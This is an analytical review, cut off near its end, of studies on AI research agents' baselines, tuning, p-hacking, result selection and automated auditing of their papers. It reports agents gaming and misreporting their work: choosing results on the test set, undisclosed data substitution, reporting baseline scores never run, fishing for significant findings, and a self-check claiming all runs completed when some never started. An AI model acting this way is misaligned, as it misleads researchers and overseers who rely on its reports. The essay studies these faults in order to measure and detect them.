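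Taking the best of four agents makes that last result easier to reach. If four agents made changes with no effect, and each had an even chance of scoring above the baseline, at least one would do so 94% of the time. The best gains on two of the benchmarks, 1.1% on ProteinGym and 1.4% on SR-CACO-2, could well be luck. Individually, the agents beat the baseline in 67 of the 80 runs, did worse in 11 and matched it in two. The averages depend on a few very large gains. Two benchmarks account for more than half of Opus's average, and its median gain is 5.6%.

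The size of a gain also depends on which baseline score is used. On six benchmarks, the reproduced score differs from the published one by more than the variation between runs, because the testbed's setup differs from the paper's. The table compares the best agent with both scores. Higher is better on every benchmark except CarbonGlobe.

| Benchmark | Published score | Reproduced score | Best agent | Gain over published | Gain over reproduced |
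|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTPBD | 57.16 | 69.87 | 73.68 | 28.9% | 5.5% |
| MassSpecGym | 14.64 | 16.14 | 18.43 | 25.9% | 14.2% |
| GEO-Bench-2 | 43.10 | 45.90 | 51.02 | 18.4% | 11.2% |
| DART-Eval | 0.515 | 0.544 | 0.591 | 14.8% | 8.6% |
| CarbonGlobe | 0.571 | 0.604 | 0.515 | 9.8% | 14.7% |
| LITHOS | 43.20 | 42.20 | 44.20 | 2.3% | 4.8% |

GTPBD is a benchmark in which models outline terraced fields in satellite images. Its released test set omits images from five countries because of licensing rules. Those countries have the hardest terrain, so the original model scores 12.7 points higher on the released set than its published score. An agent that compared its own score with the published one would have reported a 29% gain, most of it due to the missing images.

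On MassSpecGym, where models identify molecules from mass spectra, the original researchers picked their final checkpoint by validation loss. Zhong and colleagues instead picked it by the benchmark's metric, and they attribute their 10% higher baseline to this change. Opus, given eight processors and 12 hours, added only another 7.6%.

On CarbonGlobe, by contrast, the reproduced baseline was worse than the published one. The published score came from checkpoints chosen on the test set. The reproduction chose them on validation data instead, which also left less data for training. The agent's gain is therefore larger over this sounder baseline than over the published score.

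### What tuning alone recovers

For six benchmarks, Zhong and colleagues ran Opus three more times and added a tuning-only control with the same agent, processors and time limit. In the control, the agent could run random or Bayesian searches over the hyperparameters listed in the reproduced code, but it couldn't change the loss, the backbone or any other part of the design. The reproduced baseline therefore got as large a budget for tuning as the agent got for its entire search, which almost never happens in papers by human researchers.

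| Benchmark | Tuning in the original paper | Opus's average gain, four runs | Gain from tuning alone | Share that tuning recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIDMAD (dark-matter signals) | None, fixed settings | 7.5% | 3.5% | 47% |
| DART-Eval (genomics) | None, fixed settings | 6.1% | 2.7% | 44% |
| CheMixHub (chemical mixtures) | Search | 11.6% | 1.4% | 12% |
| PFDelta (power grids) | Search | 47.9% | 4.6% | 10% |
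| Mars-Bench (images of Mars) | Search | 45.9% | 4.3% | 9% |
| ATAT (changing stars) | On validation data | 0.5% | 0.2% | Too noisy to say |

Tuning explains nearly half of the gain on two benchmarks and about a tenth on three. On ATAT, one of Opus's four runs did worse than the baseline, so the gain there may not be real. On the other benchmarks, repeated runs rule out seed noise as the main cause of the gains. The control could still understate the effect of tuning, because it covered only the settings that the reproduced code exposed.

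An agent's lead over a published score can now be divided into three parts. If $b_{\text{pub}}$ is the published score, $b_{\text{rep}}$ the reproduced one, $b_{\text{tune}}$ the score after tuning alone and $s$ the agent's score, then

$$s - b_{\text{pub}} = (b_{\text{rep}} - b_{\text{pub}}) + (b_{\text{tune}} - b_{\text{rep}}) + (s - b_{\text{tune}})$$

On DART-Eval, Opus scored 0.577, which is 0.062 above the published score of 0.515. The team's reproduction, which trained all of the model's weights instead of using LoRA as the paper did, accounts for 0.029 of this lead. Tuning accounts for about another 0.015. The remaining 0.018, or 30% of the lead, comes from everything else the agent did.

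"Everything else" includes a lot of ordinary engineering. One Mars-Bench task is to find cones on the surface of Mars. Opus replaced the baseline's detector, RetinaNet (2017), with Faster R-CNN (2015), and the score rose from 16.5 to 30.4. Older methods also repeatedly beat newer ones in the reality checks. The tuning-only control couldn't produce this gain because it had to keep the baseline's detector.

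Opus's 14-model ensemble reduced the error on CarbonGlobe by 14.7%, but it took about 49 hours of processor time to train, compared with 4.5 hours for the baseline. With the same compute, the baseline could also have been an ensemble, but nobody ran that comparison.

Opus's solution to PFDelta comes closest to a real idea. The task's metric measures how badly a predicted flow of electricity violates the laws of physics. Opus added a smooth version of that metric to the training loss, so that training penalized violations directly. It also changed the learning-rate schedule and a weight in the loss. The error fell by 64.4%. Only two of the four runs found the key reformulation, and the other two gained about 30%.

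Zhong and colleagues conclude that nearly all the gains came from familiar engineering techniques and that few interventions were specific to the scientific problem. This is consistent with the results of InnovationEval, where agents failed to invent a technique as good as the human one.

### Were the human baselines weak?

If an agent can beat the best published model in 12 hours with standard techniques, that model was probably not very hard to beat. A natural conclusion is that the original researchers had under-tuned it.

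Poor tuning explains only part of the agents' gains. Ten of the 20 baselines had some tuning in their original papers, seven of them through an explicit search. The best agent's median gain was about 10% on those ten benchmarks and about 8% on the ten with fixed hyperparameters. If poor tuning were the main cause, the gain should have been larger on the second group. These groups are small, though, and percentage gains on different metrics aren't strictly comparable. In the control, more tuning improved the three baselines that had already been through a search by 1.4 to 4.6%, about as much as it improved the two that had not.

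The published models were not the best that known techniques could produce, often because of their backbone, training objective or amount of compute. This is understandable, since 16 of the 20 benchmarks come from conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where the main contribution is the data and researchers have less reason to perfect a model. Thirteen of the benchmarks appeared in 2025, so other groups have had little time to improve on the published models.

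Zhong and colleagues also selected benchmarks that left room for improvement and whose models train within six hours, so their results don't measure how easily agents would beat a typical published method. ProteinGym is a useful contrast because its baseline was the top entry on a public leaderboard. The best agent there gained 1.1%, less than the best agent gained on any of the other 19 benchmarks.

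Published baselines are not always easy for agents to beat, either. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) gave agents the data, baselines and test code of recent papers but withheld the papers' own methods. An agent running on GPT-5 improved on the supplied baselines in only 1 of 15 evaluations, by 11.5%. In one run, the same agent surpassed the solution from a paper that a leading 2025 conference chose as a highlight. AGENT4SCI used four newer models and different tasks, so the difference in results could come from better agents or from easier baselines.

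AGENT4SCI has no human comparison to settle this, because Zhong and colleagues couldn't get domain experts for long enough to attempt the same tasks. Nobody knows how much a competent researcher would have gained in 12 hours with the same processors.

### Instructions against tuning the baseline

Zhong and colleagues also wrote three sets of extra instructions, called skills, to push the agents towards bolder ideas and better use of their processors. The skills roughly doubled the average gains, from 10.4% to 20.1% for Opus and from 4.4% to 8.1% for Codex. One skill forbids the agent from re-implementing the baseline, running it with several seeds or tuning its hyperparameters.

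The rule makes sense if the aim is a better model, since working on the baseline takes time away from new ideas. But an agent that follows it can't tell how much of its gain tuning alone would produce, so somebody else has to run that control, as was done for the five benchmarks with a clear gain. Tuning alone recovers 27% of the skill-assisted gain on DART-Eval, 12% on TIDMAD and between 5 and 7% on the other three. The skills therefore seem to have added more than tuning. On PFDelta, for example, Opus used the network's prediction as the starting point for solving the physical equations, and the error fell by 91%.

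Some of the extra gain required a lot of compute. On three image benchmarks, the final models took more than ten times as long as the baseline to make a prediction. The team designed the skills after studying the agents' failures on these same benchmarks, so the doubling may not carry over to others.

A longer run shows why the hidden test set matters. Codex, using the skills, spent three days on CarbonGlobe. It trained 80 to 100 models and blended their predictions in about 277 steps, choosing each step by validation score. The validation error fell by 37%, but the submission's test error was 25% higher than the baseline's. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the validation data. However, their results list the validation score as coming from an ensemble and the test score as coming from a single model, so overfitting may not explain the whole reversal.

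### When agents choose their own baselines

In AGENT4SCI, people chose and reproduced the baseline before an agent started working on it. An agent that writes a whole paper has to choose the competing methods, get them running and decide how much effort to spend tuning them, so it has the same incentives as a human author.

Early evaluations of whole papers gave little information about whether agents' gains hold up against reproduced and tuned baselines. In 2025, the company Sakana AI submitted three manuscripts written by its AI Scientist-v2 system to a conference workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Workshop reviewers judge the finished paper and seldom re-run the baselines. MLR-Bench, also from 2025, used language models to grade agents' work on 201 research topics from conference workshops against set criteria.

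Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, used a set-up called ResearchArena to have three agents each write three papers in each of 13 areas of computer science, 117 papers in all. Two of the researchers checked every paper against the code and logs behind it and judged that none would meet the standard of a leading conference.

| Agent | Results or settings don't match the files | Experiments too limited | Experiments depart from the plan |
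|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 5% | 41% | 21% |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 31% | 26% | 18% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 77% | 82% | 33% |

The agents' written guidelines called for at least two meaningful baselines, including a strong or recent one, with the same compute and tuning for each, and forbade deliberately weak comparisons. All three agents still tended to compare their methods with older baselines, even when their own papers discussed newer ones. Kimi Code sometimes reported scores for baselines it had never run. Departures from the plan included leaving promised baselines out of the code.

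Zhang and colleagues show a tendency toward outdated baselines but don't say how many papers had them. Lack of compute is an unlikely explanation for the poor experiments in general. When the team re-ran Codex on more powerful processors, the average review score fell from 4.51 to 4.26 out of 10.

The guidelines were worse on random seeds. To keep comparisons fair, they told agents to fix one seed and use it for both the new method and the baselines, yet the researchers later counted single-seed comparisons as a sign of limited experiments. Some agents may have used a single seed only because the guidelines told them to.

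Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, suggest another possible reason for the outdated baselines, a bias toward defaults from the training data. They list it among six recurring problems in their four attempts to have agents produce a whole paper, three of which failed. A method that was standard when the model's training data ended would be a natural default. Four attempts are too few to show how much this bias matters.

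### Reviews by people who had worked on the same question

The most expert judgements of agents' comparisons come from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions, scoring one 2 and the other 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

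The lower-scoring paper was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The agent had to design an alarm for when the model's accuracy drops on new data. After several ideas failed, it proposed a simpler test that beat two published methods, D3M and Detectron, on artificially altered data. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, found three faults in the comparison:

- The agent had written its own version of D3M, although the original code was public, and had not checked that the two performed alike.
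- It didn't compare its test with D3M and Detectron on real changes in data. There, its test scored 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, down from 0.76 on the artificial ones.
- The test appeared to be the same as one existing method or a part of another, so the agent was presenting an old baseline as its own proposal.

The bad 2016 scores in metric learning came from an inaccurate re-implementation of a rival method. The agent's own automated reviewer had also warned it that beating a re-implementation is weaker evidence than beating the released code.

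The other agent handled a comparison much better. It was studying whether changes to a language model's weights could control the model's personality traits, and in its draft it claimed an advantage over steering, which adjusts the model's internal signals while it runs. After an automated review rejected the draft, the agent trained the steering method with the same budget as its own method. The advantage disappeared, and the agent acknowledged this in the final paper.

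Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that either agent had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a stronger claim. Both agents started with attractive claims and gave them up, perhaps too soon, since they often rejected ideas after tests on small or artificial datasets. Tests this small are unfair to the new method, whereas the usual fault is to favor it. The TabPFN agent then overgeneralized, concluding from a few failed attempts that nothing inside the model could provide a useful signal.

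The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions themselves. In a companion essay, AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, two of the researchers acknowledge that their well-known position in the debate about self-improving AI could have influenced the study. The complaints about D3M don't depend much on opinion, because others can check whether its code was public and whether the agent used it. A further run with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did find a dataset with real changes for the TabPFN question, but its experiments were still too small.

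Neither Kirgis and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues report how many settings the agents tried for their own methods and for each baseline. The steering experiment shows that an agent can equalise the budgets, but one case is not enough to estimate how often agents do so. Zhang and colleagues have released the code and logs of all 117 papers, so another team could count the trials without rerunning the agents.

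## Whether language models learn these habits from the literature

Agents have rerun experiments in the hope of a lucky score, omitted the reruns from their write-ups, and compared their methods with outdated baselines. These habits could come from imitating human papers, from reinforcement learning, or from the agents' instructions and selection rules. To separate these explanations, a researcher has to change one possible cause while holding the others fixed.

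### What each explanation predicts

If models favour their own method because they imitate the literature, they should do so even when nobody asks for an improvement and no score depends on one. If reinforcement learning is responsible, the habit should depend on what earned a reward in training. If agents are following instructions, the habit should grow when users press for a positive result and largely disappear when they don't.

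| Explanation | Neutral request, nothing scored | Different reward in training | Different request | Different papers in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Habit appears | Little change | Little change | Habit changes |
| Reward | Habit may persist from training | Habit changes | Little change | Little change |
| Instruction | Habit disappears | Little change | Habit changes | Little change |

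If a model shows a habit even when the request is neutral, that is evidence against instructions as the cause, but the habit could still come from imitation or reward. A model rewarded for high scores in training may keep trying to get them even when nothing is being scored. The causes can also combine, since a request for an impressive result may prompt a model to use methods it learned in training.

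### Four traps for AI scientist systems

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, designed tasks to detect four kinds of bad practice. They tested two open-source systems that take a project from a task description to a finished paper, Agent Laboratory and Sakana AI's AI Scientist-v2. They invented a classification problem so that the systems couldn't rely on remembered results. Each example is a string of coloured shapes, which is accepted if it satisfies a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol".

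In the trap for benchmark choice, the systems had to choose four of 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, listed in random order under random five-letter names. They saw only each name and the best previous score, which was higher for easier datasets. Agent Laboratory made an explicit choice in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82.4% of those it took the first four on the list. The figure was 79.6% when the list didn't show previous scores. This crude shortcut has no obvious precedent in published research.

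AI Scientist-v2 behaved more like a researcher picking easy tests. It chose datasets from the easiest of five difficulty levels 47.1% of the time when given previous scores, compared with 18.0% without them. But a dataset on which the old method already scores highly leaves little room for improvement, so a system selecting for a wide margin over its baseline would have chosen harder ones. It may have been favoring high absolute scores for their own sake, or treating them as a sign of a good dataset.

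To detect leakage of test data, the team flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so that a method that hasn't seen them can score only about 80% or 70%, even if it has learned the rule perfectly. Neither system used leaked test data in any of its 20 runs. AI Scientist-v2 reported between 97% and 100% in four runs, but in those runs it had cut down the supplied data or made up its own, and its papers didn't always mention this. Agent Laboratory also substituted data in two runs without disclosing it. In one of them, it recorded in its log that it did so to speed up training, and it reported a score of 66%, which was below the 70% limit.

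The trap for metrics used two versions of accuracy. One gives more weight to strings with many different shapes:

$$\text{SWA} = \frac{\sum_i C_s(S_i)\,\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i]}{\sum_i C_s(S_i)}$$

Here $C_s(S_i)$ is the number of different shapes in string $S_i$, and the indicator is 1 when the predicted label $\hat{y}_i$ is correct. The other version counts colours instead of shapes. The team could choose which metric to lower by flipping labels only on strings with many shapes or only on strings with many colours. A system that picks metrics to make its results look better would report only the higher one.

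Agent Laboratory instead followed the order in which the task description listed the metrics. When the shape metric came first, it reported only that metric in all 20 runs, including the ten in which the shape score was the lower of the two. It chose the metric while planning, before it had any results. AI Scientist-v2 reported both metrics in 22 of 40 runs and used neither in 16.

The systems did much worse on selection after the fact. Each has a component that judges finished experiments and picks one to develop or report. Luo and colleagues call this component a reward function, but it operates while the system runs and doesn't train the language model. They took five experiments from each of 20 projects, choosing sets whose ranking was the same on training, validation and test data. They then reversed the order of the test scores alone, so that the experiment with the best validation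 score had the worst test score. Each system chose ten times per project.

| Experiment chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | AI Scientist-v2, original scores | AI Scientist-v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 49.0% |

Only the test scores changed, so they must have caused the shift. Both systems select on the test set, AI Scientist-v2 very strongly. The designers made this possible by showing the test scores to the component that chooses, and could prevent it by hiding them. A model could also have learned to treat the test score as the one that counts, because papers give it the most prominence. The experiment can't separate these causes, because it varied neither the request nor the model's training. The models Luo and colleagues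 used, mostly the systems' defaults, also date from 2025 and are far weaker than those in current agents.

### How far the request moves the result

The best causal evidence is about the effect of instructions, because anyone can change a prompt and rerun the agent. Most of this evidence comes from statistics in the social sciences, where the counterpart of an illusory gain is a statistically significant result for an effect that doesn't exist. Trying analyses until one is significant is called p-hacking.

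In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran 4,946 analyses with four language models. Each agent received a hypothesis, the quantity to estimate and one of three datasets. The prompt had five versions, ranging from one that called the hypothesis implausible to one that openly encouraged p-hacking. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between those two versions, depending on the dataset.

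Those figures cover only the 3,303 runs that passed an automated check of their methods. The check rejected 23% of runs with the neutral prompt and 57% with the prompt that encouraged p-hacking. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most reliable of the four models, the rejection rate rose from 5% to 48%. It could evidently do the analysis properly, but did so far less often when the prompt encouraged p-hacking.

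In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026), two agents tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, using data that 73 human teams had already analysed. Each agent did 20 runs with each of three prompts: a neutral one, one in which the agent was told that it believed the hypothesis, and one in which it was told to choose, from defensible approaches, the results that best fitted the hypothesis.

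| Prompt | Claude Code (Opus 4.7): runs supporting the hypothesis | Codex (GPT-5.5): runs supporting the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| States a belief in the hypothesis | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Asks for the results that fit best | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

With the neutral prompt, both agents were about as cautious as the human teams, of which 11% supported the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates hardly changed when the prompt asked for supporting results. The share that were significantly negative rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, but the error ranges overlapped. The agent mainly changed how it reached a conclusion. Under the neutral prompt, half of its conclusions quoted a decision rule set in advance, such as requiring four of six estimates to be negative and significant. When asked for supporting results, only two of 20 did. Twelve of the plans written under that prompt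 contained no rule, and at least ten of those runs concluded that the hypothesis was supported.

Claude Code was following the prompt, so its 18 positive verdicts are evidence of obedience more than of a habit. Codex got the same prompt and mostly didn't comply. The prompt therefore matters a great deal, but a model's training determines how the model responds to it.

Milder wording can also produce false findings. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) simulated 100 trials of a job-support programme that had no effect on anything. They asked agents for a "compelling, defensible finding" and let them explore the data freely. A test chosen in advance would give a significant result 5% of the time. Four frontier agents reported one 54% to 98% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate, and GPT-6.1-Sol's was 88%.

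The data contained nine outcomes, each measured twice, which allowed 18 tests. If these tests were independent, at least one would be significant by chance in $1 - 0.95^{18}$, or 60%, of datasets. Opus 5.5's rate is therefore close to what an agent would get by running each of the 18 tests once and reporting the best result. To reach 88%, an agent would need about 41 independent tests, which it could get by also trying subgroups and different statistical models. None of the simulations used a neutral request, so they can't show how much of this searching the agents would do unprompted.

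Gunsilius and colleagues also found a way to measure such selection without reading an agent's reasons. They rerun the agent on random subsamples of the data and see whether it chooses the same analysis again. If $p$ is the p-value that the chosen analysis $q$ gives on a subsample and $p^*$ is the value the agent originally reported, they estimate

$$\lambda = \frac{\Pr(\text{agent chooses } q \mid p \le p^*)}{\Pr(\text{agent chooses } q)}$$

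A value of 1 means that the agent chooses the analysis equally often whether or not the result looks good. On data from a well-known minimum-wage study, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its analysis when the result looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same analysis every time. On the immigration data, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search but was still 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis again when the result was significant. An agent's stated intention to be careful is therefore poor evidence that it was careful.

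These studies concern hypotheses about people, so their percentages don't apply to machine learning. But research agents' usual prompts resemble the studies' prompts that applied pressure much more than the neutral ones. Karpathy's loop, LinkedIn's system and AGENT4SCI all prompt the agent to improve a score. Agents are rarely asked to find out whether a new method is better, with either answer equally welcome, so few of their run logs record what they do without pressure.

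### Do models expect new methods to work?

Published papers mostly report successes, so a model that learned success rates from them would overestimate how often new ideas work. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* proposes testing this on 200 to 500 completed clinical trials by comparing models' estimates of the probability of success with outcomes withheld from them. It reports no results. Overly optimistic estimates would be consistent with models learning this bias from the literature, but training that rewards encouraging answers could also produce them.

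*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest available test in machine learning. Three language models proposed and implemented 288 changes to working solutions on eight tasks, half meant to raise the score and half meant to lower it. Five models then predicted the new score from the code and the proposed change. After excluding failed runs, the team compared predictions with outcomes for 269 changes.

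The models showed no general bias towards the new version. For changes that had no effect, their predictions averaged close to zero. They also showed no bias towards their own ideas. A model's prediction for an idea it had written was 0.01 standard deviations higher than other models' predictions for the same idea (95% interval −0.06 to 0.08).

This is evidence against a simple version of the imitation explanation, in which a literature of mostly positive results leads models to predict that every change will help. It is weaker evidence about real research, because the predictors were shown some changes meant to do harm, which papers almost never propose. The paper also doesn't report separately whether the predictors overestimated the changes meant to help.

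Bansal and colleagues also conclude that the models underestimate large changes. They fitted a line that gives the predicted change for each actual change, and even for the best model, Opus 5.5, its slope was only 0.61. But a forecaster who can't foresee everything will always miss part of the largest changes, even if the forecasts are sensible. Someone choosing ideas by forecast needs the reverse slope, which gives the actual change for each predicted one:

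$$\frac{R^2}{\text{slope}} = \frac{0.49}{0.61} \approx 0.80$$

where $R^2$ is the share of variation that the line explains. Each extra unit of predicted improvement therefore brought only about 0.8 units of real improvement. For Kimi K3, the weakest forecaster, it brought about 0.6. The forecasts were too extreme in both directions, so an agent that runs the idea with the highest forecast should expect to be disappointed even though it has no preference for new ideas in general.

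Another test of forecasting is to predict which of two published ideas worked better. The accuracy of the system in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) didn't depend on whether the better idea was newer, although the system was slightly more likely to pick the idea with the longer description.

Optimism also depends on how developers train a model after pretraining, the stage in which it is trained on a large collection of text. *OptimismBench* (2026) asked 16 models for the probability of a good outcome and, separately, of the matching bad outcome, in 60 everyday and professional scenarios. Fourteen models were too optimistic, and the other two, Anthropic's frontier models, were too pessimistic. Alignment training, which shapes a model's behaviour after pretraining, reduced the bias in all five pairs of Qwen models and increased optimism in all four pairs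 of Llama models. Pretraining may make most models optimistic at first, but later training can strengthen that optimism or nearly remove it.

### Ideas that looked better before anyone tried them

Language models may also have learned what a promising paper looks like without learning what makes a method work. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea for a language-processing project. Experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. The researchers spent about 100 hours on each project and could change experimental details but not the method. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from then scored the finished papers.

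| Score from 1 to 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas fell significantly further on every measure and lost their lead. They ended slightly behind, but with only 43 projects this final difference could be chance.

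One would expect this from a model trained on many exciting proposals and few accounts of failed ones. But human experts gave the early scores, so the study shows that people overrated the AI ideas, not that the model did. All the ideas were new ways of prompting language models, and the system that produced them is now more than two years old.

The study also suggests that weak baselines are easy to miss in a plan, since reviewers almost never mentioned missing baselines until they saw an experiment. One reviewer then complained that a project used only "the simplest baselines" although well-known alternatives existed. The people running the projects could add stronger baselines, and sometimes did, so a poor comparison in the final paper may have been due to them as much as to the model.

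### Similar reading, different habits

Models trained on much the same papers often behave differently, which suggests that they don't simply inherit their habits from the literature. In *Open-Endedness Bench*, OpenAI's models broke the rules mostly by selecting seeds, while GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 did so mostly by training on test questions. When asked for supportive results, Claude Code complied, while Codex largely ignored the request. The analytical choices the two agents changed under that request were almost uncorrelated (−0.06 across 193 decisions).

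Nobody outside the AI companies can check how similar the models' training data was. Later training could also suppress a habit learned from papers in one model and leave it in another. The differences between models are therefore evidence against the claim that training on papers is enough to produce the habit, but not against the claim that it contributes.

Alizadeh and colleagues compared agents with human researchers on eight choices, such as which countries to include. Earlier work had found that human researchers with strong views on immigration reached different estimates through these choices. Agents prompted with an anti-immigration view changed some of their methods, but not in the same pattern, and their average estimates stayed the same. An agent that had absorbed the human bias from papers should have followed the human pattern at least roughly. With only eight choices and 20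 runs per prompt, though, a weak resemblance could have gone undetected.

The agents also planned checks that the human teams didn't. Under the neutral prompt, 90% of Claude Code's plans proposed repeating the analysis with each country left out in turn, but none of the sampled human plans did. The agents may have learned this check from methods guides rather than from ordinary papers.

There is better evidence that models copy content and defaults. One of Bertran and colleagues' datasets came from a famous study of football referees and red cards, and in pilot runs agents often stated the study's main conclusion before looking at the data. When Trehan and Chopra tried to have agents write papers, the agents similarly tended to fall back on defaults from their training data. An agent that copies a published configuration for its baseline will have an under-tuned baseline, even if it has not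 learned to favour its own method. Such copying seems the most plausible way for the literature to weaken an agent's comparisons.

Lack of skill probably doesn't explain agents' weak baselines. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, a language model that was asked for good baselines usually produced them. Agents may not do this without being asked, and training on different papers might change that.

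### An experiment that could settle it

None of these experiments changes the papers a model learns from while keeping the reward and the request the same. A developer of an open model could do that, because the whole training process would be under the developer's control. The experiment might run as follows:

1. Take a partly trained open model and make two versions of its machine-learning papers and code. One version stays as published. In the other, every baseline gets the same search as the new method, the tables include all the runs, and failed ideas appear alongside successful ones. Topics, length and style stay the same.
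2. Continue training copies of the model on each version, then give all the copies identical later training with no rewards for research results.
3. Give each resulting agent two existing methods that are equally good and equally hard to tune. Tell it at random that one of them is its own proposal and the other is the baseline.
4. Ask it to find out which is better, with a fixed amount of compute to divide as it likes. Say that either answer is equally useful.
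5. Use the run logs to measure how it divided its effort, how many seeds it ran for each method and which runs it left out of the report.

The main measurement would be the share of tuning compute that the agent spends on its own method:

$$S = \frac{C_{\text{own}}}{C_{\text{own}} + C_{\text{baseline}}}$$

Equal treatment gives $S = 0.5$. Because the labels are random, any consistent departure from 0.5 must come from the labels rather than the methods. Suppose an agent ran 100 trials that used equal compute and spent 90 of them on its own method, giving $S = 0.9$. If the scores from both searches followed the same normal distribution, the best score for its own method would beat the baseline's best by about 0.9 standard deviations on average, even though the methods were equally good.

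If models learn these habits by imitation, $S$ should be closer to 0.5 for the models trained on the corrected papers. To compare this effect with the other two, the developer could repeat the experiment with a reward for high scores in later training, with a request to make the agent's own method win, and with both, for a total of eight conditions. This would also show whether the causes reinforce each other. For instance, a reward for high scores might have more effect on a model trained on papers with weak baselines.

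The number of separately trained models matters more than the number of runs per model. Suppose the average $S$ of models trained on identical papers varies with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the developer trained one model on each version of the literature, this variation alone would give the difference between the two models a standard deviation of 0.07, however many times each model ran. A true effect of 0.1 would then be hard to distinguish from chance, so the developer would need to train several models on each version.

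Small models take less compute to train but may be too weak to run real experiments. The developer could avoid this problem by computing every configuration's score in advance and letting the agent look up results instead of training anything. Each choice would then take seconds, and the developer could alter the stored scores to see whether the agent reports a different run, much as Gunsilius and colleagues rerun agents on subsamples.

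A cheaper study could test saved versions of an existing open model from different stages of training. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) does this for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, from pretraining to later training in the OLMo-3 and Tülu-3 models. Reward couldn't be the origin of the habit if a model already gave its own method more tuning than the baselines before any reinforcement learning, but it would be the more likely cause if the preference appeared only afterwards. The study couldn't identify which texts were responsible. Models fresh from pretraining also follow instructions poorly, so the early measurements would have to use simple choices, such as which of two runs to start next.

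## How well automated auditors catch unsupported claims

Reading the logs and code behind an AI agent's paper can take far more time than most readers have, so several groups have tested whether software can check the paper's claims. Most of these automated auditors compare the paper with the records behind it and don't run experiments.

### Finding faults with and without the logs

Luo and colleagues built a detector for the four faults in their trap experiments by giving a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a separate prompt for each fault. For each fault, they collected 200 projects by the two AI scientist systems, half with the fault and half without. The detector judged each project once from the paper alone and once from the paper, logs and code.

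| Fault | Accuracy from the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code | Faulty projects caught with logs and code | Sound projects wrongly flagged with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Leakage of test data | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection after the fact | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |

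Guessing would give 50%, so the papers gave the detector almost no useful information. This was almost inevitable for leakage. The systems hadn't leaked test data themselves, so the team edited the code to put the test set into the training set and changed the logs to match. The team doesn't mention changing the papers, and if the papers stayed the same, they contained no trace of the leak. Real leakage often leaves no trace in the paper either, because people who leak data by accident don't write about it.

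The false alarms would matter more in practice than in the trial. Suppose 10% of the papers sent to a conference selected their results after the fact. The share of the detector's flags that were correct would be

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.67}{0.10 \times 0.67 + 0.90 \times 0.27} \approx 22\%$$

It was 71% in the trial, where half the projects had the fault. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with AI-written papers. Their results support this, but the detector is so inaccurate that a person would need to check any project it flags.

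### Why selection bias needs every run

Leakage is usually visible in the code, for example as a line that mixes two datasets, but selecting results after the fact may leave no trace in the code or the paper. A researcher who runs a training recipe once and one who reports the best of forty runs can produce identical papers and final code. An auditor would need to see the other 39 runs to tell that the second score is inflated.

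In the trial, the detector flagged 32% of the papers with selection bias and 25% of those without it. With the logs and code, it flagged 67% and 27%. Accuracy improved less than it did for leakage, perhaps because finding selection bias means comparing many results across a long log, while a leak can be found in one place.

An auditor also needs a complete list of runs, and a list made by the agent may leave some out. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which Anthropic's Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two sizes, but its launch script included them at only one. The agent then wrote a program to check that every run had finished, and gave it the list from the script. The program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned experiments had never started. The same kind of check would also pass if an agent had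 dropped unlucky runs from the list.

### Planted errors in a well-kept record

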